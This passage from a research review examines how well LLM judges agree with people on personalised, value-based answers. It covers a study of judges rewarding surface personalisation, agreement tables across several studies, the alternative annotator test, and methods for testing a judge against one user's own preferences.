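Zhang and colleagues suspected that some judges reward answers that only appear personalised. For example, an answer may open with "Given your interest in machine learning" and then give the same advice everyone else gets. To test this, they used GPT-5.4 to identify answers that mentioned a fact about the user, then compared each judge's ratings for answers with and without such a mention.

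People rated answers that mentioned the user's traits almost the same as answers that didn't, with a difference of 0.03 points. Several open-weight judges rated answers with a mention clearly higher. GPT-5.4 was close to people, with a difference of −0.07, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 penalized such answers too much, by 0.39 points. Models that mentioned users' traits more often in their own answers also favored these mentions more as judges (a rank correlation of 0.90, from only five models). Claude mentioned traits in only 5% of its answers.

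Answers with a mention may also differ in other ways, so a cleaner test would add the phrase to an answer and change nothing else. A developer could easily do this for values. If adding "As someone who puts family first" to Answer B makes a judge prefer it for the tradition-minded woman, the judge is responding to the phrase, because the answer still advises her to protect her career.

### What training repaired

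Training on people's labels helped with the first two steps. A small classifier flagged doubtful facts better than any of the prompted models, and the team sent the flagged facts back to the model that had extracted them for revision. In a test on 250 facts, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to over 90%.

For relevance, the team trained Qwen3 4B with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its reasoning ended in the crowdworkers' majority answer. Of the facts it chose after training, people also considered 61% relevant, up from 27%, but it found only 67% of the relevant facts, down from 94%. On the music question, its reasoning now included the point that being creative shouldn't change a factual definition. The trained model's overall accuracy was 87%. Based on the published figures, always answering "not relevant" would have scored about 82%, above the untrained models' 53%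 to 72%.

Training didn't solve the third step. Reward models trained on the crowdworkers' preferences reached a correlation of only about 0.3, roughly the same as the better prompted judges. The models' error on relevance was fairly simple to correct, since they answered yes too often. They had less to learn from in the preferences between whole answers, perhaps because the crowdworkers agreed so little and provided only 1,101 ratings.

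These crowdworkers were third parties too. They rated answers for WildChat users they had never met, whom the dataset identifies only by a scrambled internet address, and nobody asked the users themselves. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the person receiving a personalised answer should ideally judge it. The study therefore shows that judges disagree with outsiders who have read a few facts about a user, which is weaker than showing that the judges are wrong about what the user wants.

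### Do explicit criteria explain the difference?

Four other studies help show what raises or lowers agreement. In *iPrefBench* (2026), annotators and a judge checked whether agents that operate a phone had met written criteria for a user. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), six annotators used the judge's own guidelines to look for faults such as irrelevant personalisation. Annotators in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) read a description of a user and guessed which of two systems that user would find more satisfying. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) compares agreement on ordinary prompts with agreement on prompts adapted to a particular user.

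The table also includes the two main studies with first-person labels from earlier sections, by Dong and colleagues and by He and colleagues.

| Study | Who gave the label | What they saw or decided | Agreement with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Personalized RewardBench* | Annotators | Whether responses met written rubrics | 97.5% |
| *iPrefBench* | Annotators | Whether an agent met each written criterion | 95.7% (kappa 0.89) |
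| *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* | Six annotators | Whether a response had a fault defined in guidelines | 71% to 97% |
| Li and colleagues | Nine students | Which response suited a profile better | 90.1% (kappa 0.80) |
| *From Feelings to Metrics*, ordinary prompts | Annotators | Which response was better | 89.5% (people with each other: 94.4%) |
| *From Feelings to Metrics*, personalised prompts | Annotators | Which response was better for the user | 50.0% (people with each other: 40.0%) |
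| *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* | Two annotators per pair | Which system the user would prefer, or a tie | 59.0%, kappa 0.34 (people with each other: 47.4%, kappa 0.19) |
| Zhang and colleagues, relevance | Three crowdworkers | Whether a fact should affect the answer | Kappa 0.30 (people with each other: 0.43) |
| Zhang and colleagues, preference | Three crowdworkers | Which answer was better given a fact | Correlation 0.11 to 0.38 (people with each other: 0.33) |
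| Dong and colleagues, PRISM | The users themselves | Their own ratings of AI responses | 72.8% |
| He and colleagues, best setting | The annotators whose views the judge predicted | Their own preference, or "neutral" | 58.1% and 55.8% |

An obvious explanation is that agreement is high when people check explicit criteria and lower when they judge by their own reaction. The top and bottom of the table fit this. The rubric studies are all at or near the top, and neither first-person study comes close to 90%.

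The middle of the table fits less well. Agreement had already fallen in studies where nobody consulted the user, because third parties had to guess what someone else would like and guessed differently. *From Feelings to Metrics* is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, since the study used both kinds of prompt. When the prompts became personal, agreement between people fell even further than agreement between people and the judge. (The personalised sample was small, with a margin of about 21 points on the 50%, and its responses were longer and harder to check.)

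Written instructions don't guarantee agreement either. The crowdworkers and models in Zhang and colleagues' relevance task followed the same instructions, but these left open how much a fact had to change an answer to count as relevant. The students in Li and colleagues' study had no rubric and still agreed with the judge 90% of the time, probably because many of the pairs differed clearly in quality.

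Agreement therefore seems to depend on how much the criteria leave to the rater's judgment and on how different the responses are. Raters can agree more easily when checking for a list of points that one response covers and the other avoids than when judging which response a particular user would prefer. The user's own reaction also depends on things that no description of her includes, such as her pleasure at a suggestion she hadn't thought of.

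The percentages also aren't directly comparable, because Dong and colleagues removed close pairs and had their judge choose between two options, while He and colleagues allowed "neutral" as an answer. Ties had a large effect in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*. Annotators called a tie in 22% of their ratings, while one of the two judges did so in 0.6%. Excluding ties raises agreement between annotators and judges from 59.0% to 76.3%.

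To settle the question, researchers would need to collect several kinds of label for the same responses, which none of the studies in the table did. The woman could choose between Answers A and B, several outsiders could read her profile and predict her choice, and others could check both answers against a list of her stated values. If the judge agreed with the checkers 95% of the time, with the outsiders 75% and with her 65%, the differences would show how much agreement depends on the type of label.

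### The alternative annotator test

Researchers also need to know how much agreement is enough. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) test whether a judge represents a group of annotators at least as well as one of the annotators does, instead of using a fixed threshold.

The test needs at least three people to label the same set of items, usually 50 to 100 items. The researchers set one annotator aside and, for each item, calculate what share of the remaining annotators gave the same label as the judge. They then calculate what share gave the same label as the annotator they set aside. Whichever of the two has the larger share gets a point for that item, and both get one if they tie.

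For annotator *j*, let $\rho_j^f$ be the judge's share of possible points and $\rho_j^h$ the annotator's. The judge beats that annotator if a statistical test supports

$$\rho_j^f > \rho_j^h - \varepsilon.$$

The allowance ε is included because a judge is much cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for expert annotators, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers.

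Suppose the judge and an annotator tie on 65 of 100 items, the judge does better on 20, and the annotator does better on 15. Counting ties for both, their shares are 0.85 and 0.80. With no allowance, the difference could easily be chance (a p-value of about 0.2). With an allowance of 0.1, the p-value is below 0.01 and the judge beats this annotator.

The researchers repeat this with each annotator in turn and correct for the number of comparisons. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators. The researchers compare judges by averaging $\rho_j^f$ over the annotators. This average is the probability that a judge does at least as well as a randomly chosen annotator.

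In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) developed a version that doesn't need the same people to label every item. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and recalculates how well the three agree. It repeats this many times with resampled items, and the judge passes if the replacement almost never increases disagreement by more than 10%. They tested 18 models as judges, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets. The judges passed in 35% of judge-dataset pairs with a standard prompt, and in 47% with the best prompt for each. None passed on the hate speech dataset or the one about persuasive arguments.

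Passing the test means little if the annotators hardly agree with each other. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass when agreement among the annotators fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Agreement among the annotators in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* was just below this, at 0.19. The paper's judges agreed with people better than people agreed with each other, but there was little shared opinion to match.

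Both tests reward agreement with the majority, which is a more serious problem for grading by someone's values. Calderon and colleagues prove that when labels are categories, the ideal judge under their test always predicts the majority vote. Suppose two secular annotators prefer Answer B and the tradition-minded woman prefers Answer A. The researchers set her aside and compare her choice and the judge's with those of the other two. A judge that chooses B matches both of them and she matches neither, so the judge outscores her by ignoring her values.

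### Testing a judge on one person's values

The standard test can't measure how well the judge predicts the woman's own preference, because it needs several labels per item and only she can give a first-person one. Calderon and colleagues describe a variant for cases with a single trusted expert, which suits this problem well. It uses the expert's labels as the reference and compares how well the judge and less expert people match those labels.

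The woman knows best what suits her, so she could choose between answers to each of 100 questions, which would take about an hour and a half at the pace of He and colleagues' annotators. The judge and at least three other people would read her value profile and predict her choices. If the judge matched her choices as often as these people did, within the allowance, it would be a reasonable substitute for a human reader of her profile.

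That may still be an easy standard to meet, as it was with the crowdworkers in Dong and colleagues' study. Calderon and colleagues warn that weak annotators make a judge look good. A researcher could recruit people who share the woman's background or know her well, and should report how accurate those people were.

*User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to get first-person labels from ratings users have already given, without collecting new ones. The researchers build a description of each user from 80% of that user's ratings, and the judge then predicts the other 20%. They measure the error on individual ratings and separately check whether the judge's ratings rank recommendation systems in the same order as the users' own. A chatbot service could do the same with responses its users have already rated, though it would have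 to check that the ratings concern values and not just style.

The judge's accuracy also needs a ceiling, because people don't always agree with themselves. A common approach is to use agreement between people. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), GPT-5.4 reached a kappa of 0.48 with the majority of annotators, and the researchers read this against the average of 0.724 between two experts instead of a perfect 1. (The comparison flatters the judge a little, since a majority vote is usually more stable than one expert's opinion.)

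For the woman's own preferences, agreement with other people is the wrong ceiling, because they may simply have different values. She would need to judge some of the pairs again, after enough time to forget her first answers. Suppose she makes the same choice 80% of the time. If she is equally likely to waver on every pair, and a share *q* of her choices reflect her settled preference, then

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.8,$$

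so *q* is about 0.89. A judge that knew her settled preferences perfectly would match 89% of her choices. If she instead wavers only on a few pairs where she has no real preference, the ceiling is 80%. A judge that matches her 75% of the time is therefore much closer to the maximum than it seems.

The last requirement is to report results separately for people with minority values. Omar and colleagues simulated a larger and a smaller group with different views. A judge that followed the larger group passed at high rates, while one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the pool. They suggest running the test within each group, using only that group's labels. When group membership is unknown, they suggest also failing any judge that makes the labels noticeably more uniform than people's, since real differences of opinion may be lost.

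Reporting results separately also requires enough labels in each group. If only 20 of 100 first-person labels come from people whose values oppose the judge's leanings, and the judge matches 55% of those 20, the standard error is 11 points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 100 labels from such people, so researchers need to recruit these people deliberately.

Researchers should form these groups by stated values rather than demographics. For rare combinations of values, such as devout Catholicism and support for abortion rights, they may not find three people to label the same answers. In that case, they could run the single-expert version with each person they do find, and pool the differences between the judge's accuracy and the human readers' accuracy.
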